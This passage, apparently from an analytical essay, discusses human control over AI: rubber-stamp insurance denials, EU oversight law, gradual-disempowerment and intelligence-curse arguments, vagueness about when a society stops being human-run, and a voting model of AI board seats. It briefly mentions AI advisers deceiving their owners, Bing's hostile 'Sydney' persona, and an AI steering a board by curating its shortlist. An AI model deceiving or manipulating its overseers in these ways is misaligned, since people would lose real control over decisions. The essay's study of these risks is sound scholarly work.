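If a person can approve a machine's decision without controlling it, control must consist of something other than approval. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control, which they developed partly with weapons in mind. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if those reasons called for it. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

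Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. A system that pays simple pet insurance claims without human review could meet both if it decides claims for reasons that the insurer and its customers accept, and if someone who understands the system is responsible for the results.

PXDX does badly on tracking if the relevant reasons are medical. Van Terheyden's doctor ordered the blood test because of a persistent pain in his bones, but the system and the signing doctor made the decision without his file, so nothing in it could affect the result. The doctor whose name was on the letter knew nothing about the patient, so tracing leads instead to the executives who designed the list and approved the process. They understood quite well what it did. A 2014 company presentation, for example, estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals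 a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs.

This example also shows a difficulty with the account, because its two conditions do not specify whose reasons should count, and Cigna and its patients disagreed about that. PXDX responded closely to Cigna's wish to spend less, and when that wish called for a change, Cigna changed the list. If the insurer's reasons are the relevant ones, the system was under excellent human control.

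A defender of the account can reply that other rules settle which reasons count. State laws gave company doctors the job of reviewing refusals on medical grounds, so medical reasons were relevant regardless of what Cigna wanted. I find this convincing for health insurance, where the law is fairly clear, but less so for a system that ranks job applicants or news stories, where people disagree about what the system should respond to. The account is still useful in those cases because people who apply it have to say whose control they mean.

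### What European law demands

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

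If a 1.2-second signature were enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated, a company could escape the article by hiring somebody to click, and the customer would lose the right to a real review. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2018, under which a token gesture does not count and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

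The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, neither company would be properly accountable to the applicant, since the lender often couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA would not have made a decision.

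The ruling rightly considers how much influence the machine's output actually has, but it doesn't define "strongly". In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. A bank whose staff overruled one score in ten would be harder to classify, particularly if nobody knew whether they had overruled the right ones.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override or ignore a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

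These articles cover information, competence and authority fairly well, but they set no minimum time for a decision and do not expressly protect an overseer who refuses more often than the employer wants. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers companies such as food delivery apps, goes further by requiring enough staff for effective oversight and protecting those staff from dismissal or discipline for doing that job.

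*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Articles 14 and 22 both rely on human oversight being a real safeguard. It contrasts this with an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), in which people decided pretrial cases with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it made them more racially disparate.

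Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in high-risk areas, such as credit scoring or hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

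Even then, Article 14 will leave out much of insurers' claims work. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not decisions on ordinary private claims. A European insurer with a system like PXDX would probably fall outside Article 14, so its customers would have to rely on Article 22 and on someone proving how little the doctor did.

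## Could a society lose control of itself without anyone deciding to give it up?

When an insurer stops controlling its own decisions, people outside the firm can still correct it. Customers can leave, courts can overrule it, and a parliament can change the law. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks could weaken too, because markets, governments and the media would also be replacing people with AI. Nobody would have to seize power for this to happen, and every AI system could be doing what its owner asked.

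### The argument in steps

The argument covers the economy, culture and the state, and goes roughly like this:

1. These systems currently give people much of what they want, though imperfectly and not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, and partly because they cannot work without people's labour and thinking.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
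4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. People would therefore probably end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that people will not stop the process in time. Kulveit and colleagues defend this separately, arguing that those who hold back will lose out to those who don't. They consider the outcome an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and think it could end in extinction.

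### Why it matters that institutions need people

People have some influence through deliberate acts, such as voting, going on strike, boycotting companies and refusing to work in industries they dislike. The rest of their influence comes from being needed by economies and governments, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more.

One of their examples is buying a coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it mostly out of self-interest, and the customer pays for it with money earned from work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and pay for work is about 60%. Such an economy makes roughly what people want without anyone planning it, because people do most of the buying and much of the work.

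People's deliberate influence on society depends partly on their work and spending being needed. A strike has little force if AI can do the strikers' work, and a boycott matters less if households do a small part of the spending. An industry that most people find repugnant could use machines instead of workers.

Nobody has seen a society whose institutions worked without people. Kulveit and colleagues give this as a reason why institutions' dependence on people is easy to overlook, but it also makes their second premise hard to test. Slave economies needed their slaves and treated them terribly, so being necessary is not enough to ensure good treatment. It may not be essential either. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare. They vote, they have working relatives, and today's workers expect to grow old. A group can evidently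 do well without being economically necessary if it has political power and the people who are necessary care about it. It is much less clear how people would fare when almost nobody is necessary.

### Competition, and training that nobody pays for

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) imagine a company in 2030 that can replace a junior employee with an AI system for $10,000 a year. The system is faster and better than the employee and costs at least 80% less. The chief executive may like the staff, but a rival that buys the system will undercut the company.

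Drago and Laine expect most firms to begin by hiring fewer junior staff, and to lay people off only later, perhaps using a recession as an excuse. They then expect AI to replace people further up the hierarchy, until the boards of a few firms decide that it would also make a better chief executive. They call this last stage their most speculative, and accept that regulation, unions or sceptical investors could slow the process. The falling share of juniors among Anthropic's new technical staff resembles the first stage, but is weak evidence that the later ones will follow.

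A firm that has handed enough of its work to AI may be unable to take it back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI that runs essential services to a power grid, which a country can't shut off without immense harm. Once AI sets the pace of business, firms need more AI just to keep up, and people lose the skills to take over again. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would lose to one that had it. In this account, people lose control through many small decisions that each save some time or money.

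This pressure is stronger where competition is fiercer. A firm with few rivals can afford to keep people it doesn't need, and a law that binds every insurer in a country removes the advantage of cutting corners there. Firms that automate too much can also lose out to competitors, as Starbucks found when it tried to manage with fewer baristas. The pressure is probably hardest to relieve between countries, since no government can make its rivals follow its laws. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that politicians will promise to protect people's jobs, but competition will stop any party from keeping the promise.

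People may also give up roles because they expect AI to fill them, even if it can't yet. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If students expect AI to take over a profession by the time they qualify, fewer of them will train for it, and employers will spend less on teaching them. The profession then runs short of people and has to rely on AI, even if the forecast was wrong. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Geoffrey Hinton recommended, they would now have too few and be under pressure to let software do more. Employers also have a reason to choose AI that is unrelated to skill, because hiring a person involves minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while using AI brings few equivalent costs.

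### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to include beliefs, habits and values as well as art. Some of these spread because they help the people who adopt them, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. Until now both kinds have needed human hosts, which has limited the damage the harmful ones can do. A sect that forbids its members to have children, for example, must keep finding converts and will usually die out. If AI systems produce, recommend and respond to cultural material among themselves, a harmful idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it.

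The main example, a mild one, is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 sometimes became a moody, defensive and occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers reported on them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models behave similarly.

But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture doesn't need a human audience. Culture also shapes what people want, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, which makes it hard to say whether a society whose values have changed has lost control or simply wants different things. This seems the weakest part of their argument. Their narrower worry, that AI could find the messages people can't resist faster than people learn to resist them, is more convincing. Societies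 took decades to become wary of spam and addictive social media, and the next versions may arrive much more quickly.

### How one system affects another

One might hope that the three systems would correct each other. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can just as easily do harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its profits to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and the resulting policies would increase their profits, giving them more money to spend on influence. AI companies already have reason to oppose some kinds of regulation.

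A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. A government that protects people from manipulation by deciding what AI may say gains more power over what its citizens believe. If it supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on it. Such measures may still be justified, but they make people rely more on the government's goodwill.

All this shows that drift can spread between systems, but not that it will usually spread faster than societies correct it. Smoking eventually became less acceptable and governments restricted it, but only after many years and many deaths.

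### Richer but less important

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may stay well off or even get richer, but they lose influence relative to the parts of society that AI runs. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and people receive 60, of which they spend 30 on food, housing and energy. The economy then grows to 2,000 and people receive 120. They are twice as rich but relatively disempowered, because their share of income has fallen from 60% to 6% and what they want has much less effect on what the economy makes. If AI companies then bid up the price of land and electricity until the same necessities cost five times as much, people become absolutely disempowered, because they need 150 and have only 120. This can happen during a boom, even if films and medical advice are almost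 free.

Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures have little influence in the countries where they live.

Duvenaud expects a long and fairly pleasant period before anything becomes scarce. People might live in luxury flats while the machine economy keeps doubling. Eventually land, energy or something else would run short, and using an acre to support one family would start to look wasteful when the same resources could run millions of digital minds.

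Scarcity alone would not make everyone poor, though. Anyone who owns land gets richer when its price rises. The people in the example who can't afford necessities must be renting, or else their property rights must no longer protect them.

### Would it be enough to own the machines?

Wiblin raised the objection with Duvenaud that if people own all the AI systems, they get the profits and should be richer and, in a sense, more powerful than ever.

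Duvenaud agreed people should try to set up such protections, but doubted these would last. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

The aristocrats owned land when the new money was in factories, while somebody with shares in AI companies owns the new source of wealth, so the comparison is not very close. Kings are a better comparison, because they kept the title while other people took over the governing. But many also kept their palaces, so their history is a warning about losing power relative to others more than about poverty. Duvenaud admitted he had no conclusive story of how people would lose even a small permanent income, but he claimed they would be very vulnerable.

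Most people own little of the AI industry, so they would depend on the government to tax it and share the money. Duvenaud worries that this would set citizens against each other. When people earn their own living, one person's success rarely leaves another worse off, but if everyone lives on payments from a fixed budget, each group gains by arguing that the others deserve less. He concedes that they might instead demand a larger budget together.

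Redistribution could therefore prevent poverty as long as the government remained willing to pay for it. That willingness would depend partly on how much power citizens still had over the government.

### Taxes, soldiers and officials

A government funded by taxes on people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and free enough to start businesses. It also relies on most of them paying without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for skilled workers pushed even autocracies to invest in education and the rule of law, and that this helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within two generations.

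Soldiers and police give citizens a different kind of leverage, because even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. A government that badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from risks a coup, or an army that stands aside during an uprising. Individual soldiers can also refuse to fire. Officials have a similar power, because they apply the law with some discretion and can object, delay or leak.

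AI could weaken each of these. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could do much of the work of police and soldiers, and an AI official would not resign in protest. If AI also drafted the laws and advised ministers on how to interpret them, citizens might need its help to understand them. Elections could continue while having less and less influence on how the society is governed.

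Technology has changed the balance between rulers and ruled before. Drago and Laine give the example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely.

There is also a well-known argument that elites gave people the vote out of fear. In the version by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, nineteenth-century elites in western Europe faced a threat of revolution and could not calm it by promising help, because they could break their promises once the crowds had gone home. Extending the vote made the promise harder to take back. In Britain, for instance, farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830, and Parliament passed the Reform Act two years later, although it mostly gave the vote to middle-class men, not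 the rioters.

Duvenaud's explanation is instead that countries with educated and free citizens built better armies and economies and so outcompeted the rest. If he is right, people lose their leverage when machines become more useful than they are. But if people won their rights because they were dangerous, losing their jobs might even increase their leverage, since unemployed people have more time to protest.

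Duvenaud thinks this would backfire. Governments can tolerate protests today because most people have to go to work. If 30% or 40% of the population could block roads all day, a government might feel it had to restrict protest, and it would no longer need to let people move around freely for the sake of the economy.

A government cannot be sure that human police and soldiers will carry out such a crackdown, since many of them will have unemployed brothers and sisters. If machines do the policing, mass unemployment gives citizens much less leverage. The order in which a country automates may therefore matter a great deal. If it automates office work long before it automates its army, it has time to react while its citizens are still hard to ignore.

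### The intelligence curse and the oil states

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their citizens' work, usually by selling oil. Researchers use the term "resource curse" for the harm this can cause. Drago and Laine predict an "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies that earn their money from AI lose their incentive to invest in people. For example, a government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools, even if parents still want human teachers.

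They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of it in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They write that the curse is taking hold if the share from taxes on AI companies reaches levels similar to oil's in those two countries.

Evidence from oil states supports part of this. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. A meta-analysis of 29 studies likewise found that oil harmed democracy. Ross noted that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960.

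Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that countries with and without oil differ in many other ways, which could explain the pattern. They tracked countries over a much longer period, back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resources to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged 45 to have benefited or been unaffected.

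Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, the rate for countries without it was more than twice as high. They also pointed out that oil can hold a country back even as it becomes more democratic, if similar countries without oil become more democratic than it does.

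They think the change happened because foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced through better contracts. This fits Drago and Laine's theory quite well, since oil seems to have done little harm to democracy until the money went to rulers, who could use it to lower taxes and reward their supporters. Taxing AI companies heavily is the obvious way to support people who lose their wages, but it could carry the same risk, because it would give governments a large income that didn't depend on their citizens' work.

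Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example of the resource curse. It has enormous untapped mineral wealth, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But according to Ross, oil is the only resource that researchers have consistently linked to less democracy and worse institutions. If the curse doesn't reliably apply to minerals such as copper, it may not apply to computing either.

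The evidence on countries that were already democracies is also mixed. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, some find no effect, and a few find that the effect depends on how rich the country is and how strong its institutions are. This is probably the most relevant part of the research for Americans and Europeans, and it gives little support to the idea that a new source of revenue destroys an established democracy.

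*Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) describes Norway as the prime example of a country that combined great resource wealth with high growth and low inequality. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. But Norway was already a stable democracy with capable, mostly honest officials when it found oil, an advantage few countries have. It also still needs its people to do the country's work and pay much of the tax. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can manage a windfall, but not that they would survive if the population became unnecessary.

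*Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik, 2009) treats the differences between resource-rich countries as more interesting than the average. Oman and Equatorial Guinea, for example, had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

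Neither population chose its government, so even Oman's people, who were well looked after, were not in charge. Oil wealth therefore seems to predict whether an autocracy survives better than it predicts whether its people live well. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that credible threats of revolt pushed rulers such as Oman's to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap drones, and they add that a ruler who gives in can return to repression later.

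They expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the resource curse. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, and oil states still need people as soldiers and officials. AI might remove both constraints. That is a fair reason to think the danger is greater than it has been in oil states, but it also means that evidence from those states cannot confirm it.

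### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that theories of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but not feedback that could slow or reverse it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers did the same two decades later. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI. The people whose jobs are now at risk are often highly skilled, and may be better at organising than earlier workers.

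Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls the economy, and the United States regulates AI lightly. The "global and permanent" loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe would have to happen in all of them.

People may react to extremely powerful AI before it arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which expectations of such AI disrupt society enough to change how AI develops. In that case, warnings about disempowerment could help prevent it.

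This is a good objection to any story in which people drift quietly into irrelevance, but a less convincing reason to think that they would keep control. The machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, as Jedlička accepts, and a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička also allows that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before a sudden eruption. Divergence between countries helps only if those that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't. And Kulveit and colleagues do consider that resistance might fail because AI could help governments predict unrest and shut it down.

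An AI adviser that really served its user's interests would presumably point out when a policy was reducing people's influence and suggest a way to keep it. This would be a serious problem for the argument if ignorance caused the drift, but Kulveit and colleagues think the drift could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. An adviser might correctly tell an insurer that the whole industry would be better off keeping human reviewers, but that the insurer will lose money if it is the only one to keep them. Good advice helps much more if AI also makes it easier to reach agreements and check that others are keeping them, which it might.

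People have worried about machines for two centuries, and so far automation has coincided with more democracy and higher wages in much of the world. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines did narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, whereas AI may leave them very little. Their reply holds only if AI comes to do nearly everything, including the new tasks that have so far replaced the ones machines took over. The historical record is also less reassuring if it includes older technologies such as bronze weapons, and not only industrial machines such as looms.

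### What the conclusion depends on

The premises differ a good deal in how well the evidence supports them and in how much depends on them.

| Premise | Evidence | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people partly because they need them | Empirical; the history of oil states gives some support | Losing work need not mean losing influence |
| AI can replace people in nearly all work, including policing and government | Empirical, but not yet settled | People keep some of their leverage |
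| Votes and property protect people much less once nobody needs them | Disputed; evidence from existing democracies is mixed | People could be unnecessary and still rule |
| Competition makes it too costly to hold back | Disputed; it depends on whether rivals can agree | Countries could stop when they chose to |
| Drift in one system spreads to the others | Empirical, but so are many cases of correction | One system could help to repair another |
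| Land, energy or other necessities become too expensive | Speculative | People lose influence but not their livelihoods |

The last premise matters only for absolute disempowerment. The argument would also still apply to the economy and the state without most of its claims about culture. It needs the premises about replacement, about competition, and about votes and property, because if any one of them is false, people keep some means of changing course.

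Kulveit and colleagues give the premise about votes and property the least attention relative to its importance. They explain in detail why a government might stop needing its citizens, but citizens can still vote out a government that doesn't need them. The conclusion follows only if the government also becomes able to ignore election results, or if elected officials no longer make the decisions.

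## Is there a point at which a society stops being human-run?

If elected officials no longer made the decisions, people would find it much harder to notice than a government ignoring an election result, because elections, debates and signatures could all go on as before. To tell whether they still run their society, people would need to check more than who holds office.

### Five tests and three familiar cases

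Possible tests of whether a society is human-run include how much of the work people do, whether outcomes would change if people's judgments did, whether people can override decisions, whether they set the aims and options, and whether they could take back control. We can try these tests on cases where most people already agree on the answer. The British king does not run Britain, and a person who owns a few shares in a large company and throws away its letters unopened does not run the company. The pilots of an airliner do run the flight, even while the autopilot is steering.

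| Test | The king | The absentee shareholder | The pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they do most of the work? | No | No | No |
| Would outcomes differ if their judgments did? | No | Only if many shareholders agreed | Yes |
| Can they override decisions? | Yes, on paper | Only with enough other votes | Yes |
| Do they set the aims and options? | No | Hardly | Mostly |
| Could they take control back? | Very unlikely | Yes, with enough others | Yes, while they can still fly |

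The share of work is the easiest of these to measure and probably the worst guide. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026), a paper on how people lose skills that they delegate, cites research on airline pilots who fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight. That is at most about 6% of a four-hour flight, yet people still decide where the plane goes. A group can also do nearly all the work without directing any of it, as slaves on plantations did.

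A better test is to ask what would happen if people judged differently. If the king disliked a bill, it would become law anyway. If the pilots decided the weather over Lisbon was too bad, the plane would land somewhere else. The shareholder's case is harder, because one owner's change of mind makes no difference, but a majority who change their minds can remove the directors. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. For example, a shepherd with a sheepdog controls the flock without commanding each sheep.

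People can pass this test without controlling the outcome. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* gives an arms race as an example of everyone losing power at once. Each government's judgments affect the outcome, but the combined result is one that none of them wanted. Chin and colleagues therefore define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By that standard, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, for example if fake evidence made with AI overwhelmed the courts.

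A law can easily give people the right to override AI, but they may not be able to use it in practice. The British monarch can still legally refuse to approve a bill, but none has done so since Queen Anne in 1708, and one who tried today would probably lose the right. Even a veto that works doesn't amount to running a society. A night watchman who can switch off a factory's power can stop production, but he doesn't decide what the factory makes.

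Setting the aims and options comes closest to what people usually mean by being in charge, and this criterion gives sensible answers in all three cases. Its weakness is that a person can set an aim without knowing whether anybody is pursuing it, like the investors in Christiano's essay whose advisers deceive them.

The ability to take back control is a poor test of who is in charge now. Shareholders could replace the board next year, but until they do, the board runs the company. A patient under anaesthetic can't take control of anything for two hours, but nobody would say they had stopped running their own life.

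Two conditions together make a more useful test than any single one. People run a society if its aims and important outcomes would change when their judgments changed, and if they formed those judgments with a fair view of the options. Whether they could take control back is a separate question that determines how serious failing either condition would be.

The king and the shareholder are misleading examples in one respect, because the power they lack belongs to other people. Britain and the company are therefore still human-run. If everyone in Britain were in the king's position, there would be no human parliament to hold the power they lacked.

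### Offices that outlive their power

In 27 BC Octavian, who had won Rome's civil wars and would soon be named Augustus, announced that he was handing the state back to the Senate and people. The Senate still met, and Romans still elected two consuls a year. But Augustus kept command of the provinces that held most of the legions, and four years later he took the powers of a tribune, including the veto, without holding the office. The candidates he recommended usually won. In his account of his reign, he claimed that he had more influence than his colleagues but no more official power.

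A Roman reading the list of offices would have found little wrong with it, and Rome still had consuls more than 500 years later. Senators still governed provinces and judged cases, so they would have passed a test based on their share of the work. But the most important outcomes no longer depended on what they thought.

In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot distinguished the dignified parts of a constitution, which win people's loyalty, from the efficient parts, which govern. In Britain, the Queen belonged to the dignified part and the cabinet to the efficient part. Bagehot thought this division useful, partly because it hid changes in the real rulers from careless people.

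A parliament could become dignified in Bagehot's sense if AI systems drafted its laws, predicted their effects and negotiated the compromises, and the members then voted for the result. The members might sincerely believe that they were governing. They would still argue on television, and elections would still remove some of them. To find out whether they governed, someone would have to look for cases where they wanted something different from what the systems proposed, and check whether they got it.

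### One handover at a time

Historians disagree about when the Roman republic ended. Some choose 49 BC, when Julius Caesar marched on Rome, and others 27 BC. If a society hands its decisions to AI one at a time, it could be just as hard to say when it stopped being human-run.

Suppose people make all 10,000 of a country's important decisions each year. If they hand one to an AI system, the country is still human-run. Handing over a second surely doesn't change that, and neither does a third. Repeating this reasoning for all 10,000 decisions seems to prove that the country is still run by people even when AI makes all of them.

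This question is a version of the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for heap. One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one more never seems to make a heap, so a million grains are not a heap either. The same reasoning in reverse, taking away one grain at a time, makes a single grain a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the puzzle to Eubulides in the 4th century BC and mentions the philosopher Dorothy Edgington's example of a dieter to whom one more chocolate never matters.

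Most philosophers agree that the argument goes wrong somewhere, but not on where. Some think there is a sharp line that people cannot find, so that one particular grain makes the heap. Even defenders of this view admit that it is hard to believe. The view also implies that, because nobody can locate the line exactly, people can know they are on the right side of it only when they are some distance away. A country that wanted to be sure of staying human-run would have to stop handing things over to AI well before the line.

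Supervaluationists think that the way people use the word "heap" doesn't settle where the line falls. One person might reasonably start calling it a heap at 100 grains and another at 1,000. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it holds wherever one reasonably draws the line, so a million grains definitely make a heap, while "500 grains make a heap" is neither true nor false. They also count it as true that some grain makes the difference, because every way of drawing the line has such a grain. But this isn't true of any particular grain, which critics find hard to accept.

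Others say that truth comes in degrees, so "this country is human-run" could be 70% true. Each handover to AI makes it slightly less true, and thousands of these small losses add up. This view suits gradual change, but its defenders have to explain where the 70% comes from. It may also be impossible to rank all societies by how human-run they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two reddish patches can differ in hue and brightness in ways that leave neither clearly redder. Likewise, a country with human courts and an AI-run economy might be neither more nor less human-run than one with AI courts and a human-run economy.

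Contextualists think that the line moves with the situation of the person drawing it. The philosopher Diana Raffman suggested that someone who judges a series of cases one by one will at some point switch verdicts, and will then want to change the last few verdicts before the switch. Similarly, people might notice that they had lost control to AI only after it had happened, and then decide that several handovers they had thought harmless were part of the loss.

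All of these replies allow for a difference between a human-run society and one that isn't. Day and night are clearly different, even though no exact second divides them. The sorites argument also relies on every step being small, and some handovers are large. Giving AI command of the army would matter more than letting it process a thousand pet insurance claims. Jedlička cites a 2025 paper by Krook, who expects people's autonomy to decline slowly until it reaches a tipping point at which they lose control of society. Such a point would be a sharp change in the world even though the term "human-run" stayed vague.

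### Why a law may still need a line

Countries set a voting age even though nobody becomes wiser on the day they turn 18. Judging each person's maturity would take too long, and officials could turn away people whose opinions they disliked. The age could have been 17 or 19 without much harm, but having no fixed age would be worse.

A law on AI might need an equally arbitrary number, such as a minimum share of human directors on a bank's board. The alternative is a vague standard, like the European court's rule about lenders that "draw strongly" on a credit score. A vague standard lets judges look at what happens in practice, but a company can't be sure in advance whether it complies. A number is easier to check, but also easier to satisfy in name only. If the law required three human directors out of five, a bank could appoint three people who voted for whatever its software suggested.

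Nobody knows exactly at what point humans lose control, so it makes sense for the law to forbid unclear cases too, even though some of those handovers to AI would have been harmless.

### Who can settle a choice?

Some decision-making bodies have an exact point at which they stop being human-run, and researchers can find it by counting. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to find such points. Moon is a mathematician and Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research institute.

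The basic unit of analysis is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a choice whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. On a five-person board with majority rule, any four who agree are decisive but not minimal, because three would be enough.

Moon and Boudreaux propose to track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members a minimal coalition needs, and who those members are. They also describe three ways AI can reduce people's say: people can lose their place in decisions, AI systems can gain one, or AI can settle which options the decision-makers see (agenda control).

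If two people leave a five-person board and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide. That concentrates power, but people still hold all of it.

If AI systems take some of the five seats instead, any three votes still win. There are still ten minimal winning coalitions of three members each, but some of those members are now AI systems.

| AI seats | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AIs only |
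|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI seats, the three people can decide alone only if they all agree. With three AI seats, the AIs can decide without either of the two remaining people, who now need the support of at least one AI to win. That single replacement changes which group can decide alone, so the reasoning about grains of wheat doesn't apply here.

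These figures assume that each AI votes independently. Two copies of the same model might always vote together, in which case they would win unless all three people voted against them. Suppose the pair and each of the three people are equally likely to vote for or against a proposal. It passes 87.5% of the time if the pair votes for it and 12.5% of the time if the pair votes against it. One person's vote changes the chance only from 37.5% to 62.5%, so the pair has three times a person's influence with twice the votes.

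Shared models are common enough to make this a practical concern. Chin and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88% of the language-model use that businesses pay for through APIs. They worry mainly about many companies failing at once, but this concentration would also make it likely that AI directors, whether on the same board or different ones, shared a model and its mistakes.

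Counting votes can also mislead us about who is in control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes an imaginary man called Zelig who has no opinions and adopts those of whoever is sitting closest. On a committee of three with majority rule, Zelig always wins because he and his neighbour form a majority. He is therefore a dictator in the technical sense used in social choice theory, even though he only copies his neighbour's opinions.

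If an AI director faithfully voted as its owner wished, the owner would really control the seat. Likewise, an AI would control the seat of a human director who always voted as it suggested. To tell who controls such a seat, one has to see whether the director's vote changes when the other party changes its mind.

### A hundred options cut to three

Now suppose all five directors are people who think for themselves, and they want to choose a factory site. An AI system looks at 100 sites and gives them a shortlist of three. The directors debate the three and vote. All ten minimal coalitions still consist entirely of people.

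Assume for simplicity that the directors would agree on how to rank all 100 sites if they had time to study them. The system can get their 40th choice approved unanimously by listing it alongside their 70th and 90th. It can do the same for any site except the two that the board would rank last.

The system could do damage even without a preference of its own. If it picked the three sites at random, the board would end up with about its 25th choice on average, and the board's favourite would have a 3% chance of being on the list.

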